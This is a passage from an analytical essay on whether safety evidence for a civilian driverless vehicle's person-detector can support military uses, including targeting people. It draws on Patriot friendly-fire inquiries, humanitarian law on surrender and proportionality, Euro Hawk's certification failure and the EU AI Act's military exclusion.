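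Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were based on the many types available worldwide, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The British inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado met the broad criteria as it descended towards its base.

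Several safeguards then failed together. The Tornado's identification transponder, which should have answered the battery's coded radio query, had a fault unknown to its crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode, and its own communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on generic threats, not on those specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

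*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command nevertheless concluded that the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. A reviewer who checked only whether the soldiers obeyed the rules would have found little wrong, but the British inquiry listed the rules themselves among the contributing factors.

In the Navy case, two Patriot batteries mistook the aircraft for a missile, and soldiers violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The public summary did not give the cause of the misidentification, so it is unclear whether both batteries erred for the same reason. Still, a second unit of the same design is a weaker check than a different kind of sensor. The military took more than 20 months to release its findings and decided against disciplinary action,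 according to *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004).

Better testing alone might not have saved either aircraft. The Defense Science Board noted that the encrypted identification system had already performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It recommended repairing that system, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control over Patriot. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, asked in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all, since no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war.

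### Renewing the evidence

An army may still be able to get good evidence if it identifies the missing conditions, avoids some of them and tests the others. For the first task, it can use the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), which the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, published in June 2026. The compendium describes military operations on land, at sea and in the air, set in two fictional wars. Each scenario includes favourable, adverse and uncertain versions of variables such as civilian presence, weather and communications.

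The scenarios leave out specific weapons, military doctrine and rules of engagement so that each country can add its own. Users can start with an existing system and ask how they could use it lawfully in the scenario, or start with the intended use and work back to technical requirements, such as how accurate the sensors must be. For use C, a ministry could go through the scenarios with the developer's test records and mark every condition the trials never included. That would turn some unknown gaps into known ones, much as engineers try to do under SOTIF.

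The catalogue can't fill those gaps, since it is meant to structure analysis. Persi Paoli and colleagues offer no legal conclusions, and their template has no entry for how often each version of a variable will occur. Without those frequencies, and with an enemy who may pick the worst case every time, the army has to test each combination of conditions as if it were the only one. Four variables with a favourable and an adverse version each give 16 combinations. Showing an error rate below 0.1% in every one would take about 48,000 independent trials without an error, and the enemy might still find a condition outside those 16.

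A narrower mission reduces that number. *Bootstrapping confidence* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) points out that vehicles with limited tasks in protected places, such as a heavy truck in an open-face mine, are easier to develop and assess. A supply truck that stays inside a guarded base has some of the same advantage, because the fence and guards keep out many of the conditions its makers never tested. Outside the fence, the army could have the truck stop whenever it meets smoke, and monitors of the kind proposed for transfer assurance could warn that conditions have changed. But then anyone with a smoke canister could halt a convoy, and although a stopped truck would avoid running people over, its cargo and any soldiers travelling with it would be left in the open.

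Retesting works best when conditions change slowly. If 3,000 trials take three weeks and the enemy changes its disguises every two weeks, the results will always be out of date. Armies may also be unwilling to wait for results. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used AI to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign. They question whether the Pentagon can evaluate such systems before deploying them.

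An army can also hire people to try to fool the detector before the enemy does. Even one success reveals a weakness that engineers can fix or commanders can avoid. If a team tries 3,000 disguises and none works, the rule of three doesn't apply, because the team chose the disguises rather than drawing them at random from those the enemy will use. The army has learned only that the detector withstood that team, with the time and knowledge it had, and an enemy with six months to study a captured truck may do better.

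## Why avoiding harm and lawfully causing it need different top claims

With enough trials, an army could show that its detector still finds people in smoke or camouflage. Whether that is worth doing depends on the top claim, the statement that all the arguments and evidence in a safety case support. For the unarmed supply truck in use A, the army can copy the truck company's top claim almost word for word. In use C, where the detector nominates people as targets, finding people is only a small part of what the army has to prove.

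### Two top claims

ISO's standards and the UN rules both call for the absence of unreasonable risk, which ISO 26262 defines as risk that is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. The claim covers everyone on or near the road, so the truck has to brake for a fleeing burglar as it would for anyone else. Fewer injuries are always better, and engineers can express the goal as a maximum injury rate per million miles.

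A top claim for use C might be that, in the permitted conditions, forces can direct the weapon only at lawful targets and keep harm to everyone else within legal limits. An injury rate can't measure success here, because it would be the same for a weapon that killed ten enemy fighters in a day as for one that killed ten farmers.

| | Driving (uses A and B) | Targeting people (use C) |
|---|---|---|
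| Top claim | No unreasonable risk to anyone on or near the road | Force only against lawful targets, with limited harm to others |
| What the system has to establish | Whether somebody is there | Whether forces may lawfully attack that person at that moment |
| Result of a false alarm | A needless stop | An attack on a protected person |
| Result of a miss | A collision | A lawful target escapes |

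Use B, in which the detector keeps an armed vehicle from hitting people, belongs in the driving column even though the vehicle carries missiles. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the law of war requires forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all their military operations. Driving to a firing position is a military operation, so this duty applies to Use B. The driving claim goes further than the duty because it also protects an enemy fighter standing in the road. This makes the engineering easier, since a vehicle that brakes for everyone doesn't have to tell fighters from civilians.

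### The same detector in uses B and C

If a detector misses one person in 1,000 and the armed vehicle in use B encounters 10,000 people, it detects about 9,990 of them, which is a good result. Suppose a weapon uses the same detector and nominates everyone it finds as a target. If 100 of the 10,000 people are lawful targets, the weapon nominates all or nearly all of them, along with about 9,890 people whom the law protects. Improving the detector for use B would slightly increase the number of protected people nominated.

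The army therefore needs a second classifier that separates lawful targets from everyone else. Suppose it flags 95% of the lawful targets and 1% of the rest:

- lawful targets flagged: 95% × 100 = 95
- protected people flagged: 1% × 9,900 = 99

More than half of the 194 people on the list are protected. Yet the classifier is right about 9,896 of the 10,000 people, an accuracy of 98.96%, which is slightly below the 99% that a program would get by never flagging anyone.

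Conn and colleagues ask exactly what a recognition rate of 96% would mean, and this example shows why a buyer should ask too. The classifier classifies 99% of all people correctly and finds 95% of the lawful targets, but only 49% of the people it flags are lawful targets. A supplier could truthfully advertise any of these figures. A commander deciding whether to approve an attack needs the 49% figure, which also depends on how many protected people are nearby.

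The army can't excuse the 99 as incidental harm. Proportionality concerns bystanders who may be hurt when forces attack a lawful target, but this weapon would be aiming at the 99 themselves. An operator who checked the list and rejected nine out of ten wrong nominations would still leave about ten protected people on it. Conn and colleagues warn that a supervisor may trust the system too much, in which case more would remain.

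The classifier's error rate would have to fall to about 0.01% to reduce the expected number of wrongly flagged people from 99 to one. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30,000 independent trials with protected people and no mistakes to show this. The truck company's trials can't count towards that total because its images are labelled only "person", with no record of whether each person was a fighter, medic or farmer, and none of the volunteers was surrendering.

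The two uses also call for opposite settings. Let *p* be the probability that the system's label is correct, *F* the cost of acting on a wrong label and *M* the cost of failing to act on a correct one. Acting has the lower expected cost when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If hitting a person is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the vehicle in use B should brake whenever the probability that somebody is there exceeds about 0.01%. If attacking a protected person is 100 times as bad as letting a lawful target go, the weapon in use C should hold fire unless the probability of a lawful target exceeds about 99%. Engineers who tune a detector for use B accept many false alarms so that it misses almost nobody. Their test results give little information about how many false alarms would remain at the much stricter setting for use C.

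The figure of 100 is also much harder to defend than the 10,000. It implies that one wrongful attack is acceptable in exchange for a hundred lawful targets, but the law sets no such ratio. Under Additional Protocol I, a person is presumed to be a civilian in case of doubt, and the ICRC describes the decision as an assessment of whether there are sufficient indicators to warrant an attack. An engineer who picks a number to define "sufficient" is therefore interpreting the law.

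### Status depends on conduct

A sensor can detect a person's shape or body heat, but whether that person is a lawful target often depends on conduct, intention and circumstances. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A camera would record the same theft whether he meant to sell the weapons or help the enemy. If he wants to sell them, he remains protected. If he is taking them to help the enemy, he is participating directly in hostilities, and forces may attack him while he does so.

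Fighters can also become protected. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British organisation Article 36, lists who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight: anyone in the power of the other side, anyone defenceless because of wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness, and anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender.

There is no agreed way to surrender. According to the ICRC, Canada and the United States understand a white flag as an offer to negotiate, while Belgium and France understand it as surrender. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising his hands may produce much the same sensor data as a soldier about to shoulder one. A wounded soldier might lie still, wave incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help.

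Engineers could write a testable requirement for part of this. For example, in at least 999 of 1,000 trials, the weapon must not attack a person who holds both hands above the head for one second. A weapon that failed this test would clearly be unfit for use against people, but one that passed might still kill a man who tried to surrender with a broken arm and could raise only one hand. Developers could add requirements for white cloths, dropped rifles and motionless bodies, but they could never list every case.

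Standards for self-driving vehicles have the same difficulty with unknown scenarios, but a vehicle can deal with it by avoiding anything it doesn't recognise. A weapon that treated every unfamiliar posture as protected could still mistake a wounded soldier for one who is fighting, because both may crouch, crawl or lie still, and these postures are familiar. A rule cautious enough to spare every wounded soldier would leave few people the weapon could attack.

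The ICRC argues that using weapons that cannot recognise surrender or helplessness could, in some circumstances, violate the ban on conducting hostilities on the basis that there will be no survivors. It considers this especially likely with swarms, which could strike many people who had already surrendered or were helpless.

Umbrello and Wood would extend protection further. They argue that as autonomous weapons become far more capable than human soldiers, the soldiers facing them will increasingly be "in the power" of those weapons and should count as *hors de combat*. Improving a weapon could then make it unlawful to use against the soldiers it was designed to target. Armies are unlikely to agree, since they have long bombed infantry who couldn't shoot down the aircraft. But if the argument is right, a soldier's status would depend partly on the weapon, so a classifier couldn't determine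 it from an image of the soldier alone.

### Judging advantage and alternatives

Engineers can do much to help estimate the expected civilian harm, which is one half of the proportionality judgement. They can calculate how far fragments will fly, estimate how many people will be within that distance at a given hour, and test those estimates against past attacks. Indirect effects, such as patients dying because an attack has cut off a hospital's electricity, would be harder to include, but the ICRC counts these too if they are reasonably foreseeable.

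The other half, the military advantage, depends on the battle. For example, destroying a bridge could be proportionate on Monday, even if it would probably kill two civilians, because an enemy brigade is about to cross and the attack would save a town from being overrun. If the brigade has crossed somewhere else by Tuesday, the same attack may be excessive, although the bridge looks the same and the expected harm hasn't changed. Governments also disagree about how much of a larger operation to count when judging the advantage. The ICRC accepts that the value of a strike on one radar can come from its role in a wider attack on an air-defence system, but only if the strikes are really part of the same operation.

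*Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) tries to express this judgement as a number. It simulates a planning cell in which a human operator and an AI system assess an attack together. When the operator delegates authority to the AI cautiously, the proportionality score stays slightly above zero. Elsewhere in the simulation, military advantage falls sharply below zero while civilian damage stays high. The paper presents these results as evidence that the model is useful.

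The model may help planners think about delegation, but its score doesn't test lawfulness. Military advantage falls partly because the model makes it depend on how much authority the AI has. In a real war, a bridge is just as valuable when software isn't allowed to help plan the attack. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) is more cautious. It calls for people to consider an AI system's results in the current situation, weighing the threats it has detected against the risks of responding, and says this will usually involve human control.

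Some precautions are easier to engineer. Developers can build and test functions that report what the weapon detects, accept a cancel command and switch the weapon off after a set time. But the law requires commanders to take all *feasible* precautions, which includes choosing among the weapons they have. The ICRC says a commander may have to use a slower, remotely controlled drone instead if it would let an operator see a family arrive and call off the attack. Testing the autonomous weapon can't establish which other weapons the commander had at the time of an attack.

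### Human judgement or measurable limits?

The ICRC concludes that human judgement is indispensable. Machines can carry out technical tasks, but people have to determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that judgement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise notes that governments agree people must retain responsibility because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) quotes the law professor Marco Sassòli as saying that "only human beings are addressees of International Humanitarian Law".

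This establishes who is responsible, but not how much that person may rely on a machine. A commander might argue that choosing a well-tested weapon and an empty stretch of sea was an exercise of human judgement. The ICRC's other argument is harder to answer. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The ICRC regards each attack as beginning when somebody activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that others disagree. On that view, the commander would have to be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make, in the whole area and for as long as it is active, would be lawful.

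Others put more trust in measurable requirements and limits on use, such as the limits on time and area in the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons. Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, notes that the 2023 version added the limit on area and requires measures to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons work, where the older text used "ensure". He calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic for a learned component, since no amount of testing could ensure that it always behaves as intended.

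Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) breaks human control down into questions a weapons reviewer could investigate:

- Is the target profile (the sensor data that the weapon treats as a sign of a target) specific enough, and what else might match it?
- Can the commander limit the area and the time in which the weapon may strike?
- What does the weapon report back, and can the commander switch it off or change its settings?

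The answers affect one another. A weapon with a broad target profile might need a smaller area and a shorter time than one with a narrow profile. A commander can also reduce the number of wrong nominations without improving the network, by choosing an area with fewer protected people. If only 50 were there, the 1% error rate would produce an expected 0.5 wrong nominations instead of 99. Article 36 doesn't think reviews alone are enough and wants a new legal duty to maintain human control, but some governments have argued that national reviews under existing law suffice.

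Weapons treaties provide precedents for both positions. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. Engineers can check all these conditions. For landmines, governments adopted rules in 1996 on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could stay active. Most then decided that such limits were inadequate for mines set off by people and banned those mines in 1997, but left mines aimed at vehicles under restrictions.

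The difference between people and objects also matters for limits on area, because soldiers, unlike incoming missiles, can surrender. A commander can choose an area without civilians, but wounded and surrendering soldiers come from the same group as the targets. If 20 of the 100 fighters in a trench are out of the fight, a classifier that can't tell them apart from the rest and flags 95% of everyone there will flag 76 lawful targets and 19 protected people. Limits on area can't exclude those 19, because they are in the same trench as the lawful targets.

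It is also uncertain how well anyone can measure how such weapons behave. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute told the British parliament's Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that military planners expect greater precision, which might allow smaller explosive charges. Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office told the same committee that nobody had yet demonstrated improvements in accuracy or reductions in collateral damage. He also said it wasn't clear whether proven methods existed for testing systems that may respond differently when testers repeat a trial. This testing problem applies mainly to weapons that adapt. A frozen network usually gives the same answer to the same image, although a slight change in the light may change the answer.

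Even a measurement that works may provide only part of what a lawyer needs. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* counts how often language models select civilian targets in military decisions, and how often they select objects used by both civilians and armed forces. Deliberate attacks on civilians violate the principle of distinction, so the first count is direct evidence of a serious fault. The second count only helps reviewers see where the risks are, because an attack on a shared object might be lawful or unlawful depending on the expected harm and the alternatives.

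People who favour measurable limits can fairly respond that human judgement is often poor in practice. The Australian Army's professional-development site The Cove describes an officer who has 90 seconds to decide whether to authorise a strike based on algorithmic targeting, with no written standard to apply. The officer invents a procedure, the strike goes well, and the article attributes this to luck. Human approval given this way offers civilians little protection. Human judgement also needs measurable requirements, such as a minimum time to decide and an image clear enough to show whether someone is wounded.

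The two sides are closest on weapons that attack objects such as missiles and warships. The ICRC notes that forces already use autonomous weapons against these, generally where there are no civilians and often with a person supervising. In such places, a commander can judge beforehand that practically everything matching the target profile will be a lawful target, and test results can support most of the rest of the argument. When the targets are people, that judgement is likely to be out of date by the time the weapon strikes. Measurable requirements are still useful, but someone has to look at the particular person shortly before the attack. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 3 December 2026) goes further and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

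### When stopping is dangerous

A driverless vehicle in trouble normally tries to reach a minimal risk condition, usually a safe stop. The armed vehicle in use B may be safer moving elsewhere than stopping. If it halts on an open road within sight of enemy artillery, it endangers any soldiers on board and in the vehicles behind it, and its missiles may never reach their firing position.

Suppose the detector reports a person ahead, but there is only a 2% chance that somebody is really there. Driving on would kill that person, so the expected loss is 0.02 lives. Halting gives the enemy a 1% chance of killing three soldiers, an expected loss of 0.03. The lower expected loss justifies driving on only if a soldier and a passer-by count equally, and if the commander may endanger the passer-by to reduce the danger to the soldiers. The commander should decide this under the duty of constant care,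 and engineers shouldn't settle it by quietly changing a braking threshold. The vehicle might also have better options, such as slowing down, steering around the spot or reversing behind a building, each of which would need its own argument and tests.

In use C, the cautious response is usually not to attack. The US directive lets a weapon either stop or ask an operator if it can't stay within its limits, but jamming may prevent it from asking. CSIS describes the radio link to an operator as a critical weakness of today's drones, most of which crash or drift off course if the enemy cuts it. Without a link, the weapon should abort the attack by itself.

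Aborting isn't always harmless. If a ship's defensive gun holds fire because it can't identify an incoming missile with enough confidence, the crew may die. If a drone breaks off an attack and self-destructs over a market, it could kill more people than the original strike would have. A 1907 convention on naval mines already addressed this problem by requiring certain mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them. The ICRC wants similar features in any autonomous weapon that users can't supervise and deactivate, with a backup in case the first mechanism fails.

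An abort function also has a minimum distance, like a truck's stopping distance. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres a second. If the software takes half a second to recognise a surrender, the operator takes another half-second to confirm it, and the drone takes one second to turn away, the drone will travel about 56 metres in those two seconds. If a soldier drops his rifle when the drone is 40 metres away, it can't turn away in time to spare him. A requirement that the drone "shall abort on recognising surrender" should therefore specify the minimum distance at which the abort works.

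### Who bears the risk

Unlike passengers, who choose to ride in a robotaxi, pedestrians don't choose to share the street with it. But they may benefit from safer traffic, can vote for politicians who regulate the company, and can sue if it injures them. These are imperfect substitutes for consent, but they help explain how a society can decide that a risk is reasonable.

The substitutes are much weaker in war. Soldiers accept some danger when they enlist, though conscripts have little choice. Civilians near an enemy supply route have no vote in the country that sends the vehicles and may have no court to complain to. Under MIL-STD-882E, the troops who will use a system have a say before an official accepts a serious or high risk, but these civilians do not.

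Autonomy can move danger from one group to another. CSIS cites the rescue of a two-person American aircrew shot down over Iran in April 2026, which involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, and argues that it makes economic and moral sense to put robots at the front and pull people back. This clearly makes sense for the crews, but whether it also makes civilians safer depends on what replaces the crew's own observation. A pilot who has left the cockpit may have more time to study a picture from a drone, but a detector with a 1% error rate could put 99 protected people on a target list while its owners face no danger.

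This is another reason "unreasonable risk" doesn't work as the top claim in use C. The army would be deciding what is reasonable for people who get nothing from the weapon and can't object to it. The law of war deals with this by giving these people protections that don't depend on what risk the army considers acceptable. The top claim has to refer to those protections directly.

### The claims a weapon and a vehicle share

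The army can still reuse parts of the vehicle's safety case below the top claim. Conn and colleagues recommend assessing each autonomous capability separately, because path planning is generally uncontroversial even when using facial recognition to find human targets is not. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon makes a similar distinction, excluding weapons that navigate by themselves but don't select and attack targets by themselves.

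| Claim for a weapon in use C | Who can establish it | Could evidence from driving help? |
|---|---|---|
| It follows its planned route | Engineers | Yes, for a ground vehicle in similar conditions |
| It stays inside the permitted area | Engineers | Partly; they must add tests with jammed or false satellite signals |
| It stops when an operator tells it to | Engineers | Partly; they must also test the weapon's own abort function |
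| It attacks only what matches the target profile | Engineers | Very little |
| Everything that matches the profile there will be a lawful target | The commander, with legal and intelligence advice | No |
| The expected civilian harm is not excessive | The commander | No |
| No feasible alternative would endanger civilians less | The commander | No |

The army can reuse, for example, the hazard analysis for staying inside a permitted area. A driverless car needs to know whether it is still where it is allowed to operate, and in the Qualcomm engineers' example, a hands-off driving feature failed because it mistook which road the car was on. If false satellite signals shift a weapon's estimated position by 500 metres, it could attack a village outside the permitted area while its own records show it inside. The weapon would need a second way to find its position, such as comparing camera images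 with a map, and a rule to abort when the two positions differ.

The engineers also have to check how the parts affect one another. Conn and colleagues warn that an error in one component can cause errors in others. A braking system with an excellent record may stop an armed vehicle where its camera has a poor view, and the target classifier must then work from a worse image than any in its trials. Machine learning creates a similar problem over time. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, applies the US directive's retesting rule when machine learning changes a weapon's operating state. The army would then have to retest functions such as navigation and abort too, even if the engineers meant to change only the target classifier.

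## When military evidence is offered for civilian approval

Suppose a company has supplied an army with driverless trucks for three years and now wants to sell them to supermarkets. It will offer those three years as evidence that the trucks are safe. A road regulator could use some of this evidence, but probably not the part the company values most.

### Methods, opponents and rough ground

American engineers developed system safety for the missile programmes of the 1950s and 1960s, and the first MIL-STD-882 dates from 1969. A hazard list drawn up under this standard can be broader than a civilian one. Guldal and Andersson compare the standard with the 1996 edition of ARP4761, a guideline for civil aircraft. ARP4761 deals with conditions that affect an aircraft and its occupants and that at least one failure helps cause. If a drone's detector misses a glider while all its parts are working,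 nothing has failed and the drone has no occupants. An engineer who read the civil definition literally might leave this hazard out, but it clearly belongs on the military list, which includes harm that occurs without a failure.

Guldal and Andersson note that the military standard covers how to document a safety analysis but not how to find the technical risks in a particular design. A regulator could therefore accept the method and still ask why the hazard analysis has no entry for children running out from behind parked cars.

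Armies also test equipment against people who are trying to defeat it, which civilian developers do less often. This experience is useful for public roads because people interfere with civilian vehicles too. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, the kind of simple trick that a military test team looks for. Every trick that works against the army's truck reveals a hazard the regulator should know about, regardless of the truck's cargo.

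Experience in harsh conditions is good evidence for milder ones when the two differ only in severity. If a camera mount has survived 5,000 hours of vibration stronger at every frequency than anything on a motorway, it will very probably survive the motorway. But driving on rough ground doesn't test how well the detector finds people on a crowded street, so the company would need new trials for that.

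### What "combat-proven" leaves out

Manufacturers call equipment "combat-proven" when armed forces have used it successfully in war. This matters to a military buyer, who wants to know that the equipment works under fire and that soldiers can repair it. A civilian regulator is more interested in how often it hurts people who have nothing to do with the mission. A drone that completes nine missions out of ten and crashes on the other may be a great success in a war, but an aviation authority would want to know where it crashed and whether it could have hurt anyone there.

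The armed forces may also have knowingly accepted a higher risk. Suppose a large military drone has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a fatal failure over a working life of 20,000 flight hours, which is equivalent to 25 fatal failures per billion flight hours. Under MIL-STD-882E, an official could accept this as a serious risk. Civil rules for large aeroplanes require each type of catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which engineers usually interpret as no more than one per billion flight hours. The drone's failure rate would be 25 times that limit, even though the military followed its own rules. A civil authority might set a different limit for drones, but it couldn't simply adopt the military official's decision.

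Even an accident-free record may say little about the accident rate. The rule of three, which limits the failure rate *p* to about 3/*n* after *n* clean trials, assumes that somebody reports every failure. If people report only a fraction *r* of them, the chance of a reported failure in each trial is *p* × *r*, so the limit becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *r*)

Suppose the army's trucks have driven 40,000 hours without a reported failure to detect a person, and that they met one person every ten hours, or 4,000 in total. If every failure was reported, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.075% per encounter. If the army reports only one missed person in five, the limit rises to about 0.375%. The regulator can't calculate a limit without knowing both the number of encounters and the share of failures that were reported.

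Both numbers are hard to establish in a war. A driverless truck has no driver to notice that it nearly hit someone, and if a shell destroys the truck, its recordings may be lost too. A unit under fire is unlikely to report a near miss. Soldiers might record a truck in a ditch as a combat loss when its software steered it there. Even when they investigate properly, the army may classify the report. The software may also have changed several times, so the 40,000 hours could be spread across half a dozen different detectors.

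A proven-in-use argument requires a company to show that it would have heard about failures, and a company with a military customer often can't. This standard is stricter than common sense. A truck that has worked for three years in a war is probably not badly designed, and a regulator can reasonably take that into account when deciding what to test first.

### Euro Hawk

Germany learned at great expense that a good flying record doesn't guarantee certification. Euro Hawk was a German version of the Global Hawk, a large American reconnaissance drone that had already flown over Afghanistan and Iraq, and it carried a German system, ISIS, for intercepting radio signals. The defence ministry paid to develop one test aircraft and planned to buy four more, but cancelled the purchase in May 2013.

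EuroHawk GmbH, the company set up by the American and European manufacturers, responded to critical press reports by stating that the system had "performed flawlessly and safely throughout the entire flight test program". That may well have been true, but safe flights by one aircraft don't establish that its design meets the airworthiness requirements. Guldal and Andersson explain that an airworthy aircraft has to conform to its type design and be in a condition for safe flight. An authority certifying a type needs evidence about the design itself, such as how the aircraft behaves when a flight computer fails, because the certificate will apply to every aircraft built to that design.

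Euro Hawk was a military aircraft, so it didn't need a civil type certificate. But it would have had to share controlled airspace with airliners, and German military certification also required evidence about the design. According to the FDP-Fraktion's *Euro Hawk* (2013), a statement by one of the governing parties during the parliamentary inquiry, the American partners either couldn't supply some of the necessary documents or weren't allowed to send them under US rules. Germany would have had to produce that evidence afterwards, which would have taken a lot of time and money. The difference between missing and forbidden documents matters because a security clearance lets an assessor read a secret test report but doesn't help if the report was never written.

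Secrecy was at least part of the problem. German MPs wrote in the preamble to a later parliamentary question, the Bundestag's *Beschaffung der hochfliegenden Spionagedrohne Triton durch die Bundeswehr*, that the US government had classified Euro Hawk certification documents as secret. The manufacturer promised to release such documents for Triton, the proposed successor. Triton also had protection against icing and a weather-radar function, and the manufacturer had been developing a system to avoid other aircraft. But in 2020 the ministry dropped Triton too and chose crewed business jets, partly because of doubts about certification in European airspace.

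The Euro Hawk debate involved three separate sums of about €600 million, which are easy to confuse. They appear in the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 17/252* (2013), the record of the German parliament's debate on the inquiry:

- About €600 million had gone into development, according to the opposition Social Democrat Rainer Arnold.
- The four additional aircraft would have cost another €600 million, according to the Christian Democrat Markus Grübel, whose party led the government.
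- Certification would have cost a further €600 million, also according to Grübel, with no guarantee of success.

Closing the certification gap would have doubled the price of each of the four aircraft, from €150 million to €300 million. Grübel warned that Germany might have paid this and still ended up with five aircraft fit only for technology museums.

Officials had known about the risk for more than a decade. In the debate, Joachim Spatz of the FDP quoted warnings from 2001 by the head of the armed forces, who said that flying in controlled airspace would require extensive work and that America's willingness to release technology was important. The project went ahead anyway, and in 2004 officials decided to certify the test aircraft separately from the later ones. In 2010 they postponed type certification to concentrate on the prototype. According to the FDP statement, officials had also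 underestimated the risks of America's continuing changes to the Global Hawk, which the party considered the main reason for the rising costs.

According to Grübel's summary, the main findings of Germany's Federal Audit Office were that the negotiations before the contract were naive, because officials failed to recognise or properly assess the certification risks, and that the ministry's leaders acted once they were told about the problems. Shephard Media's *Inquiry investigates Euro Hawk failures* reports that the auditor Angelika Bauch also told the inquiry that project controls "did not work" and that the ministry should have reassessed the programme in 2011.

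The parliamentary inquiry ended without agreement on who was to blame. The governing parties cleared the defence minister, Thomas de Maizière, and spread the blame over several of his predecessors. Arnold replied that at least six documents should have prompted the minister to deal with the problem. The debate took place three weeks before a federal election, so both accounts should be read with some caution. Spatz said that 93% of the costs had been spent or committed by the time the ministry's leaders learned of the difficulties. A buyer that wants to certify foreign equipment should therefore make access to the design evidence a term of the contract, since it has little bargaining power once most of the money is spent or committed.

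Euro Hawk's problems did not come from a learned component. The supplier of a learned component would have to hand over even more, including the training data, the test data and a record of every version of the weights. For a military detector, the training images alone might reveal where an army has been flying its drones.

### Where the EU's military exclusion ends

The EU's AI Act sets rules on data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 2(3) excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The exclusion applies whether or not the system has been modified, and whether a company or an army uses it. The Act therefore doesn't cover an unchanged civilian detector used only in a military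 truck.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Under Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a military system comes within the Act if someone later uses it for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes, even temporarily. Whoever puts it to that use should make sure it complies. A company that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes from the start has to ensure compliance itself.

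Although the supermarket truck comes within the *EU AI Act*, the Act leaves most of the regulation of road vehicles to vehicle law. Its detailed requirements for high-risk systems don't apply directly to road vehicles. Instead, Article 109 requires the European Commission to take those requirements into account when it writes certain vehicle-safety rules. The truck's maker would therefore deal mainly with a vehicle approval authority.

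Under EU law, makers of vehicles designed for the armed forces may apply for type approval but don't have to. A truck could therefore serve in an army for years without any civilian authority having examined it. To sell the truck to supermarkets as a fully automated vehicle, its maker would need to have the driving system assessed against the EU's technical specifications. Approval authorities or the test organisations they appoint, called technical services, carry out this assessment under rules amended by the European Union (2026).

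The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed some of the AI Act's civilian rules but kept its military exclusion. A new Article 60a lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in products such as vehicles, to check whether it meets the Act's requirements. To do so, a member state must adopt a testing framework and notify the Commission, and the company must agree a test plan with the responsible authority. Such tests could help the maker of a former military truck, because it needs evidence from ordinary streets more than another year of wartime evidence.

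Another amendment comes close to solving the problem of hidden failures. If a second company turns an AI system into a high-risk one, for example by changing its purpose, the original provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. But this rule is in Article 25, which isn't among the few articles that apply to road vehicles. Even for other products, a provider can avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier that sold its system only for military purposes could also argue that the Act never applied to that system, so a civilian buyer would be wise to demand the same information in the contract.

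The amendments also moved machinery into the group of products that the Act regulates mainly through other laws. A mine-clearing robot adapted for quarry work would therefore fall mainly under the EU's machinery rules. The Commission has to add AI requirements to those rules, and the requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Who may see the evidence

A company that wants approval under UN Regulation No. 185 has to show its safety case to an authority and report on its vehicles after launch. The public may see very little of this because safety cases contain commercial secrets, but the authority can ask for the test data and refuse approval if the company won't provide them. Weapons reviews rarely have an outside reader with these powers. For the *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) asked governments how they conduct reviews and who may read them.

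| Evidence | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Safety case under UN Regulation No. 185 | The approval authority |
| Belgian weapons review | People with a need to know, although the review isn't classified |
| Dutch weapons review | Government employees with a need to know |
| German weapons review | Decided case by case under German law |

The Dutch restriction protects operational information and manufacturers' secrets, but it also hides information that could be useful to others, since the Netherlands has approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. If a condition says that forces must not use a sensor in heavy rain, a civilian buyer of the same sensor would want to know why.

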